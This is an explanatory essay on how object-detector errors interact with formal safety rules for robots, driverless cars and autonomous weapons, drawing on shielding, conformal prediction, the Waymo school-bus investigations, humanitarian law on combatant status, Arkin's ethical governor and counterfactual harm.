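The result depends heavily on speed. A car with a maximum speed of 1 can always stop in a single step, so only the last label matters, and it stops for the pedestrian 67% of the time. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is the exact distance to cell 56. It has to slow down at every step. In the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" will slow it, with a combined probability of 12/15. In the tenth step, only "pedestrian" will do. The chance of stopping is

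$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895$$

or about 9%. Badithela and colleagues print this product as 0.895, apparently with the decimal point in the wrong place. The higher figure is impossible here, because the last label alone has only a 67% chance of being right. A provably correct controller combined with this detector would break the rule more than nine times in ten.

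The chance of stopping generally falls as the starting speed rises, because a faster car makes fewer observations of the pavement and has less room to recover from a wrong one. A small exception is that, with a maximum speed of 10, a car that starts at 10 is slightly more likely to stop than one that starts at 9. The car that starts at 10 has to brake at every step anyway, so mistaking the pedestrian for an object makes no difference until the end.

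### Precision and recall pull the rules apart

Designers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall, on the view that it is better to stop for nobody than to miss somebody. Badithela and colleagues tested this by building matrices for different combinations of precision $p$ and recall $r$. In these matrices, the detector reports a pedestrian on a pavement without one with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\left(\tfrac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

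For the car with a maximum speed of 1, the consequences can be calculated by hand. A detector with 90% precision and 70% recall makes the car stop for 70% of pedestrians and stop needlessly at about 4% of other pavements. A detector with 60% precision and 95% recall makes it stop for 95% of pedestrians but also stop needlessly at 32% of other pavements. Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern for a car with a maximum speed of 5.

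Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising precision or recall alone cannot satisfy all the rules. A detector that always reports a pedestrian has perfect recall, but it makes the car break the rule against needless stops whenever the pavement is clear. If the detector reports a pedestrian only when it is certain, it can reach perfect precision, but the car will drive past many people without stopping.

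The calculation gives each rule its own probability but does not rank the rules, so the designers must still decide how many needless stops to accept. The model is also much simpler than a real street. The pedestrian never moves, and the controller uses only the newest label, whereas real tracking software combines several. The simulation draws each label independently of the previous one, and this assumption is the most likely to mislead.

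### A thousand encounters

Suppose a much better system overlooks a person in only 0.1% of encounters. If each encounter is independent of the others, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 encounters is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The care robot has a person in view about 200 times a night, so it would reach 1,000 encounters in five nights. At that pace, a miss rate that seems negligible still produces about one miss a week. A miss breaks the rule only if the robot then does something harmful.

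Errors are rarely independent, because the same blanket, darkness or half-closed door can cause a miss each time. Suppose that in the 1,000 encounters the robot meets each of 100 residents ten times, and that it recognises a resident either every time or never. If it misses 0.1% of residents, the average is still one miss per 1,000 encounters. But the chance of any miss falls to $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%, and any resident it misses is missed all ten times. A manager who looks only at the average will not see that the rule fails to protect a particular person.

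Correlated errors can also make the 0.1% figure wrong. The first section's detector missed 10% of people in single checks. If the robot takes three pictures before it acts and the misses are independent, it will miss a person in all three $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. But if whatever hides a person in the first picture also hides them in the other two, the rate stays at 10%, and 1,000 encounters produce about 100 misses instead of one.

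In the simulated car, persistent errors have the opposite effect. If the detector repeated its first label throughout, the car that starts at speed 10 would stop 67% of the time instead of 9%, because it needs ten suitable labels in a row and a suitable first label would guarantee the rest. Correlation between labels therefore raises the chance of success when every label has to be right, but lowers it when one correct label would be enough.

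Persistent errors also make violations harder to discover. The simulated detector can see the pavement from anywhere on the road, so if its errors are independent from one step to the next, a car that has just driven past a pedestrian will probably label her correctly a step or two later. Its record will then show a pedestrian and a car that failed to stop. If the error persists, the record won't show a pedestrian, and the violation will go unnoticed.

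### Passing probabilities to the rule

One remedy is to give the rule the detector's scores instead of a list of labels. This builds on shielding, in which a program checks a learned controller's actions and blocks any that would break a rule written in linear temporal logic (LTL). According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If that model records the sofa as empty, the shield will not stop the basket.

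*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the true-or-false inputs with probabilities. A neural network estimates from the image how likely each safety-relevant fact is, and a logic program combines these estimates into $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. The shield then adjusts how often the robot chooses each action. With $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the original probability of choosing $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

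$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} P(\text{safe} \mid s,b)\;\pi(b \mid s)}$$

The woman under the blanket had a "person" score of 0.31. If that score is an accurate probability, putting the basket on the sofa is safe with probability 0.69, and putting it on the floor is safe with probability 1. Before the shield was applied, the robot would have chosen the sofa with probability 0.8 and the floor with probability 0.2. The shield lowers the probability of choosing the sofa to 0.552/0.752, or about 73%. It uses information that the threshold discarded, but it barely changes what the robot does, because the formula makes dangerous actions rarer without forbidding them. The builders could also forbid any action less than 95% likely to be safe. That would protect the woman, but they would have to justify choosing 95%.

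If the detector proposes no box for the woman at all, the rule receives no probability to work with.

### Asking a person

A robot that is unsure could stop and ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. A language model proposes possible actions, and KnowNo keeps a subset of them. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks for help if there is more than one.

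KnowNo selects the subset by conformal prediction, a statistical method that also works for a detector's labels. The builders collect $n$ cases with known answers and record the score the model gave the correct answer in each. For a tolerated error rate $\varepsilon$, the cut-off is the score in position $\lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor$, counting from the lowest. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, this is the tenth-lowest score. In a new case, the robot keeps every answer that scores at or above the cut-off. The set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time if new cases come from the same mix as the old ones.

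This remedy does not catch confident errors. With a cut-off of 0.22, if "empty sofa" scores 0.62 and "person" scores 0.31, both stay in the set, so the robot asks. If they score 0.90 and 0.05, only "empty sofa" stays, and the robot puts the basket down without asking.

The 90% figure is also an average over all cases. If one case in fifty involves a person under a blanket, the set could leave out "person" in every one of those cases and still contain the right label 98% of the time. The builders could calibrate separately for covered people, but only if they thought to treat them as a group.

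The person who answers the robot's question can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause, but the events show that a correct question can still lead to a false label in the record.

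### The school-bus investigations

The Austin incident was one of many in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. The official documents do not support the explanation that the cars failed to recognise the buses.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta about an autonomous Waymo car. The car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of a stopped school bus near students who were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

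Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars were stopping or had stopped for the school bus, then set off again too early. Waymo had designed them to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car yielding to a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on. Waymo changed the software in November 2025 so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority.

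If this account is right, the cars applied "school bus" correctly but misapplied "impeding", which depends on predicting what another driver wants to do. A more accurate bus detector would not have helped. The mistake was also correlated across vehicles, because 3,067 of them received the affected software. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

This account comes from the manufacturer and does not cover everything that happened afterwards. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the violations, so the later ones are not yet evidence for or against classification errors.

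### Monitoring the detector from inside

A monitor can avoid the Monday-and-Tuesday problem by using something other than the labels. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal activity of a lidar detector. At each moment, it computes simple statistics, such as the average and the maximum, for each channel of the detector's intermediate layers. A small second network uses these statistics from four successive moments to estimate whether the detector has just missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead.

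The researchers tested the monitor on 6,019 moments from 150 recorded drives. The detector had missed at least one road user in 918 of them, or about 15%. They scored the monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher alarm score to a random moment with a miss than to a random moment without one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. Their best version scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a similar monitor that used only one moment at a time.

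Yatbaz and colleagues also tried using the detector's own confidence as a warning, expecting it to be lower when the detector had missed something. This scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. They think this is probably because misses tend to happen in crowded scenes, where the detector is also very confident about some of the objects it does find. A robot that monitors itself by checking its confidence could therefore find that confidence highest when it has missed something.

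The internal statistics contain some information about misses, but not enough to act on. When set to catch 95% of the moments with a miss, the best monitor also raises an alarm in 75.9% of the moments without one. Overall, a car using it would receive an alarm in nearly four out of five moments. At a target of 99%, every version had a false alarm rate of at least 91.9%. If the target is lowered to half the misses, the false alarm rate falls to 23.9%.

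An alarm also doesn't indicate which road user the detector missed, so the car could slow down but couldn't steer to avoid that particular person. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor as a cheap supplement to other evidence, not as the only safeguard. If a lorry blocks every laser pulse that would have reached a pedestrian, the detector's internal activity may contain little trace of her. A second sensor in another position might detect her, but it would cost extra.

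### Weighting errors by their consequences

Builders can also try to reduce the misses that matter most. Ordinary recall counts a missed cyclist in front of the car the same as a missed van 100 metres away. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, calculate recall separately for objects that will hit the car if nobody changes course, objects that could hit it before it can stop, and everything else. In the recorded drives they used, 952 of 27,973 labelled objects fell into the middle group and none into the most dangerous one. Ordinary driving data may therefore contain none of the situations in which a miss is most serious, so Bansal and colleagues recommend simulating them.

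They also ignore the object's class, so a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle counts as found. This makes sense if the only rule is to avoid collisions, since the car should not hit either. But driving systems also use labels to predict how objects will move, as in the Uber crash, and a score that ignores labels would not count mislabelling as an error.

The metric in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) includes the severity of the collision that a miss could cause. It multiplies a detector's score by 0.9 if the impact would do almost no damage, 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, 0.5 if it risks serious ones and 0 if it would probably kill someone. In one street scene, a detector finds five of nine road users and reports nothing that isn't there, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. Its safety score is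 0 because one of the four road users it misses is a cyclist whom the car could kill.

Volk and colleagues chose these multipliers themselves, along with the verbal ratings for the final scores. On real street recordings, the detector YOLOv3 found only 60% of the labelled objects and scored 0.48, which they rate as "good". They compared their score with other detection scores but not with accidents, so no evidence from actual collisions supports that rating.

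In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a score that penalises a detector for placing an object farther away than it really is, or for failing to cover the side that faces the car. Across detectors, this score had a correlation of 0.925 in absolute value with the rate of simulated collisions, against 0.699 for average precision, the usual measure. They also trained a driving system with a related formula, so that it learned to be most accurate about the nearest parts of each object. Its collision rate in tests on recorded drives fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its score on the standard detection benchmark dropped slightly, so selecting by that benchmark would have favoured the version that collided more often.

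All these scores require the true position of every object, which human annotators supply for recorded drives. They can help a builder choose a detector before the car goes on the road, but the car cannot use them while driving to recognize that it has just failed to detect someone. They also measure danger by collisions, so a miss that leads a care robot to push a walking frame out of reach would barely lower the detector's score.

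## Combatant as a legal status

"Combatant" is harder to recognise from perception than "person" because it names a legal status. A detector can count a pedestrian as a person without knowing who employs her or what she plans to do. Whether someone is a combatant depends on the kind of war and the organisation he belongs to, and neither has a fixed appearance. An army doctor may wear the same uniform as the infantry around her and carry a pistol, yet the law does not class her as a combatant. An infantryman on leave is still a combatant when he is wearing jeans. A rifle is not enough to identify a combatant either, since a farmer may carry one only to guard his goats.

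This also undermines the usual way of testing a detector, which is to compare its output with annotators' labels. To label the combatants in a picture reliably, annotators would need membership lists, orders and an account of what each person did before and after the picture was taken.

### The legal tests

International humanitarian law limits how the parties to a war may fight. It allows them to attack enemy combatants but forbids attacks on civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation, promotes this law and publishes guidance on it.

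Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian in a war between states as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few other groups of fighters. The ICRC's *Civilian person* mentions one of these groups, the *levée en masse*, which consists of inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invading army. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

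A camera can detect a uniform, a badge or a rifle, but people who do not belong to an army share no visible feature. A uniform is a reasonable proxy for membership when both sides wear one, and the law requires combatants to let their enemies identify them. The ICRC explains that states have long argued over how strict this duty should be, because weaker states wanted to be able to draw on extra people to keep fighting under occupation. It also notes that the law of civil wars does not explicitly use the concept of a combatant, mainly because states do not want to give anyone a right to fight against them. In those wars, a civilian is someone who belongs to neither the state's forces nor an organised armed group, and such a group may have no uniform.

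Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Sensors can register raised hands, a white cloth or a warm body on the ground, but they cannot directly register whether the man on the ground is unconscious or waiting to shoot, or whether the raised hands are a surrender or a signal to his comrades. The article covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight. If any soldier on the spot would have seen that a man was surrendering, it is hard to see how a commander could excuse an attack by saying that the weapon's detector missed it.

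Civilians lose their protection against attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that sets three criteria for direct participation: a threshold of harm, direct causation and a belligerent nexus. Every Casualty Counts' *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains that a specific act must meet all three.

To meet the **threshold of harm**, an act must be likely to damage the other side's military operations or capacity, or to cause loss of life or property among protected people. A drone's camera can record a man digging beside a road at night, but the likelihood of harm depends on whether he is burying something like a bomb or a drainpipe.

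**Direct causation.** The act must cause the expected harm in one step, for example as an integral part of a particular combat operation. Someone who drives shells to a gun that is firing probably meets this criterion, but someone who drives the same shells from a factory to a port does not. The truck and its load look the same on both trips. A drone following the truck could record where it went, but it would also need a model of the operation to work out what the delivery contributed.

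The act must have a **belligerent nexus**, meaning that its purpose must be to support one party to the conflict against another. A robot cannot establish this purpose just by locating gunfire with a microphone and seeing on camera who is shooting at the soldiers. The shooters could be a family using necessary and proportionate force to defend itself against an unlawful attack, or a gang robbing an army payroll for its own profit, and in both cases the nexus is missing.

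A classification can also become outdated within hours. A man may be open to attack while he buries a bomb at night and protected again by morning, although he looks the same.

The criteria are disputed. Krebsbach (2017) argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and counts too few acts as direct participation. Two lawyers with a complete film of the truck's journey could therefore disagree about whether its driver was participating directly. Better sensors would not settle the matter, because the lawyers would be disagreeing about how to apply "direct", a term with open texture, and how to balance the two aims.

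### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a program to apply such rules to an armed robot. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that regulates a steam engine's speed. Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. He adds that the robot, like a soldier, acts only in support of a mission people have given it.

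The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It receives the proposed attack, any intelligence available from a military network, and the output of the perceptual system, which gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty $\lambda$. The governor's long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, and nobody can change these prohibitions without special two-key permission. Its short-term memory holds constraints from the mission's rules of engagement, which can forbid or require an attack.

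One of the prohibitions protects cultural property. The governor must block an attack whenever this formula is true:

$$\mathrm{TargetDiscriminated} \land \mathrm{TargetNearCulturalLandmark}$$

While the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility, the governor works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the certainty $\lambda$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ that people set before the mission. If it does not, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre to get a better view.
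2. It evaluates the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies. If a target it had already identified has since surrendered or been wounded, it changes the target's status to noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. It checks whether a rule of engagement requires the attack, and blocks the attack if none does.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least collateral damage, and rejects the attack if even this is too much for the target's military importance.

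Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy is surrounded by a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that leaves both buildings undamaged but may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the attack because a table that the researchers filled with hypothetical values allows limited collateral damage for a target that important.

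Step 1 relies on target discrimination, which the designers call a major assumption. In both scenarios, the drone has already identified the enemy before the governor runs. Once the score $\lambda$ reaches the threshold $\tau$, the governor records TargetDiscriminated as true, and the prohibitions do not use the score. Step 2 relies on a second detector, for surrender and wounds, which the design also leaves to perception.

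In the cemetery scenario, the simulation represents everyone at a soldier's funeral as enemy troops, although the mourners would probably include his parents and neighbours. The governor blocks an attack on them because the cemetery is protected as cultural property. That rule would not have protected any of them if they had gathered at a farmhouse.

### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

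Suppose a drone watches a district of 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants. Its classifier flags 95% of the combatants (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly leaves 95% of the civilians unflagged (its specificity). These figures are invented, and it is generous to assume, as this example does, that every person's status is settled.

The classifier flags 19 of the 20 combatants. It also flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. The share of combatants among those it flags is

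$$P(\text{combatant} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 20}{0.95 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 980} = \frac{19}{68} \approx 28\%$$

The other 72% are civilians. The classifier is right about 950 of the 1,000 people, but there are so many civilians that a small error rate among them leads it to flag more civilians than combatants.

The same classifier's flags would be far more reliable at a front line that most civilians had left. If 900 of 1,000 people there were combatants, it would flag 855 combatants and 5 civilians, so more than 99% of those flagged would be combatants. A commander therefore can't work out how likely a flagged person is to be a civilian from a specification sheet that gives only sensitivity and specificity. The commander also needs to know what share of the people in the area are combatants, and in a war against fighters without uniforms, may have sent the drone to find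 that out.

### Distinction and surrender

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected to autonomous targeting in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) and *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He argued that robots using the sensors of the time could detect little more than that something was a human being. He also argued that programmers had no definition of "civilian" precise enough to turn into code, because the law defines civilians by what they are not and leaves the rest to common sense. In his view, robots lacked the understanding of a situation that this common sense requires.

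His point about sensors is dated, because current vision software can recognise weapons, uniforms and gestures. His point about definitions does not depend on sensor quality. Article 50 gives a programmer a list of groups to exclude, but a picture that shows a man's rifle may not show whether he belongs to any of them.

Guarini and Bello (2012), in *Robotic Warfare*, concentrate on wars fought among civilians, where a robot cannot rely on uniforms. They argue that the robot would have to work out what people believe, want and feel to tell who is a threat. A man who runs shouting towards a checkpoint could have the same speed and direction whether he is attacking it, warning the soldiers about a bomb or looking for his son.

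Their argument needs one qualification, because the ICRC's guidance ties belligerent nexus to the objective purpose of an act, not to the person's private motives. A robot that saw the man throw a grenade at the checkpoint would not normally need to know whether he hated the soldiers or did it for money. Before he threw anything, though, the robot would have to predict what he was going to do, and his intentions would be the best guide.

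Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) is about surrender. A surrendering soldier changes his legal status by communicating an intention, so a weapon can respect the surrender only if it recognises that communication before it strikes. Sparrow does not conclude that every weapon needs this ability. If the time between launch and impact is short, the target has little opportunity to surrender, and a shell in flight cannot accept a surrender either. He thinks that weapons that are highly autonomous, or that have a long interval between release and impact, will remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

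This distinction is useful because it ties the requirement to how an army uses a weapon. A missile that strikes twenty seconds after launch and a drone that patrols a valley for a day could carry the same detector. Failure to recognize a white flag would be a much more serious objection to the drone, because people would have had all day to surrender to it.

An army might try to make surrender easier to detect by announcing a fixed signal, such as a radio beacon or a particular posture. This would turn surrender into a counts-as rule with a measurable condition. But Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, including a recruit who has no beacon and doesn't know the posture. A simple signal would also be easy to fake, which might tempt the army to ignore it.

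### Doing better than soldiers

Arkin's thesis is that autonomous systems could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. He does not claim that they would be perfect. Soldiers misidentify people too, and they may kill from fear, anger or a desire for revenge, which robots lack. On this view, critics should compare a robot's errors with those of the soldiers it would replace.

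That comparison is fairer than demanding an error-free machine, but a machine that passes it may still flag mostly civilians. Suppose soldiers looking at the same district identified combatants with only 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They would flag 18 combatants and 98 civilians, so 84% of those flagged would be civilians. The machine's share is lower, at 72%, but attacking everyone it flagged would still kill far more civilians than combatants. The comparison must also include what soldiers do after they first suspect someone. They can often call out to him, search him or ask a neighbour who he is. If they did so and the machine attacked at once, the machine could do worse despite its more accurate classifier.

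Evidence that soldiers commit abuses supports only part of Arkin's case. A robot without anger will not beat a prisoner in revenge, but lacking anger does not help it decide whether a man with a shovel is burying a bomb. No published trial has compared a robot with soldiers on that task under combat conditions.

Arkin also replies that a robot can hold fire when in doubt. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, so he has a reason to shoot first. A robot can be put at risk of destruction and moved closer for a better look. This is an advantage when only the robot is in danger. When it is guarding a convoy or a hospital, waiting puts other people at risk, which creates a reason to shoot first similar to the soldier's.

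### Can the doubt rule be a threshold?

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The governor turns this into the condition $\lambda \geq \tau$, so anything below the threshold counts as doubt. This is the obvious way to program the rule, and the builders must at least state how much uncertainty they will accept.

The treaty does not specify how certain an attacker must be that a person is a combatant. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A government that reads the rule this way might set a lower threshold than one that applies the presumption whenever there is any reasonable doubt. If it chose 95% and the certainty estimates were accurate, about 5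 of every 100 people attacked at that threshold would be civilians.

The certainties may also be accurate in testing and wrong in the field. Suppose the builders tested the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians and adjusted its scores so that 95% of the people who scored 0.95 were combatants. The odds for such a person were 19 to 1. In the district, the odds before anyone looks are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives

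$$\frac{19}{1} \times \frac{1}{49} = \frac{19}{49} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{combatant}) = \frac{19}{19+49} \approx 28\%$$

A governor with a threshold of 0.95 would therefore permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. For a 95% probability that a person in this district is a combatant, the evidence would have to be 931 times as likely for a combatant as for a civilian, which corresponds to a score of about 0.999 on the test scale. If the district had 2 combatants instead of 20, the same score would give a probability of about 65%.

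Taking more pictures of a farmer may add little information, because a classifier that mistakes the farmer's hoe for a rifle in one picture will probably do so in the others.

Even a well-calibrated threshold covers only doubt about facts that the classifier represents. Lawyers may disagree about whether a truck driver is taking a direct part in hostilities even when he is certainly delivering shells. If the training labels counted all such drivers as combatants, the classifier could score him at 0.999, and the governor would register no doubt. The governor would also register no doubt when the classifier is confidently wrong. The doubt rule can include a threshold, but someone must also justify the number, estimate the share of combatants in each place, and refer legally uncertain cases to a person.

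### The 2026 talks

States discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, would have prohibited attacks on civilians with these weapons and required their users to respect the principle of distinction. It placed the legal duties on people and called for a human assessment of them, but did not explain how a machine could tell a civilian from a combatant.

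This division of labour makes the machine's task easier only if people can classify the targets in advance. A commander who knows that a trench holds only enemy soldiers can send a weapon that detects people there. He cannot do this in a village, where civilians may also be present, and even in the trench he cannot know whether someone will surrender before the weapon arrives.

In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the latest draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it lacked a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations for civilians and for wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. It proposed prohibiting any autonomous weapon that would be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or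 whose target profile represents people.

The ICRC also wanted to limit the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning can be a military objective by use, but it may be carrying schoolchildren when the weapon arrives. A warship's status doesn't change in this way. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against such objects, generally where there are no civilians.

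Under the two proposals together, a weapon would not have to detect combatants. It would have to detect warships and tanks, which have characteristic shapes, and it would be banned from targeting people, whether or not they are combatants. Some difficulties would remain, since a tank's crew can surrender or abandon it. The proposals would also give up the benefit Arkin hopes for, because a robot that may not target people cannot take over the decisions about targeting people that soldiers now make badly.

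The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting the following week. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment set no legal standards beyond existing law.

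Before the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block the proposal.

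On 21 November, the conference agreed on a weaker mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* quotes ICRC official Cordula Droege as saying that the organisation does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons.

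## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

A care robot grips two nursing-home residents by the upper arm, one as she falls and the other as she stands at a window. Both get the same bruise, and the robot's force sensor records the same grip both times. Most people would say the robot harmed only the second resident. The cases differ in what would have happened without the grip, and a robot cannot detect that the way it detects a person.

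### Conditions that a user can protect

In *The First Law of Robotics*, an early attempt to give software something like Asimov's First Law, Weld and Etzioni (1994) avoided defining harm. They asked how an agent that plans its own actions could obey an order without doing damage in the process. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has copied to tape.

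Their solution lets the user list conditions that the agent must protect. With $W_0$ for the state of the world when the agent receives the order, $W_j$ for the state after its $j$-th action, and $\theta$ for any choice of particular things for the variables in $C$, a plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if

$$\forall j\;\forall\theta:\quad W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta$$

Anything that satisfies the condition $C$ at the start must still satisfy it after every action. To protect the files, the user sets $C$ to "file $f$ is on tape or still on the disk". Before the planner adds an action, it checks whether any effect of that action would break a constraint. Deleting an uncopied file would break this one, so the planner must either copy the file to tape first or not delete it. These constraints override orders. A weaker kind, restore($C$), lets the agent break a condition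 temporarily, for instance by decompressing old mail to search it, as long as it restores the condition by the end. If restoring the condition conflicts with the order, the agent follows the order.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent an explicit model of harm, such as a utility function over states of the world. But the agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan. Making it prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless would also take too much computation. A list of protected conditions is quick to check, and the user decides what goes on it. They did not claim that such a list was the right way to formalise the First Law.

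Their constraints compare the world with how it was when the order arrived. This works because they assume that the agent has complete and correct information and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. A falling patient violates the second assumption. If catching her would bruise her, a robot with the constraint dont-disturb("$x$ has no bruise") is not allowed to catch her, because she has no bruise beforehand. The relevant comparison is with how she would have been a second later if the robot had not caught her.

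They also left open the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction. They suggested a constraint could specify whose actions the agent should police, up to "everyone". But such an agent might tidy up while people were still working, or refuse useful jobs to keep looking for dangers to prevent.

### Counterfactual harm

On a widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone when she would have been better off, on balance, if the agent had not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a quantity that a program can calculate.

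In one example, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The death rates are the same, but doctors prefer treatment 1. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of everyone who receives it, would have lived without treatment, whereas nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have.

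The calculation needs a structural causal model, which lists the variables, how each depends on the others, and how likely the various background conditions are. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in context $x$, with outcome $y$. Let $\bar a$ be a default action chosen for comparison, $Y_{\bar a}$ the outcome it would have had, and $U$ the utility of the person affected. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

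For each outcome $y^*$ that the default action might have had, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if she would have been worse off, and weights it by how likely that outcome was.

Suppose the robot catches a falling patient firmly and bruises her. The amount of harm calculated for this same catch depends on the default action it is compared with. A bruise counts as −1, a fall as −10, and a gentle catch that leaves no mark as 0. If the default is to do nothing, the harm is max{0, −10 − (−1)} = 0. If the default is a gentle catch, the harm is max{0, 0 − (−1)} = 1. If the home has instructed the robot to grip firmly and the programmers use that instruction as the default, they compare the action with itself and the harm is again 0.

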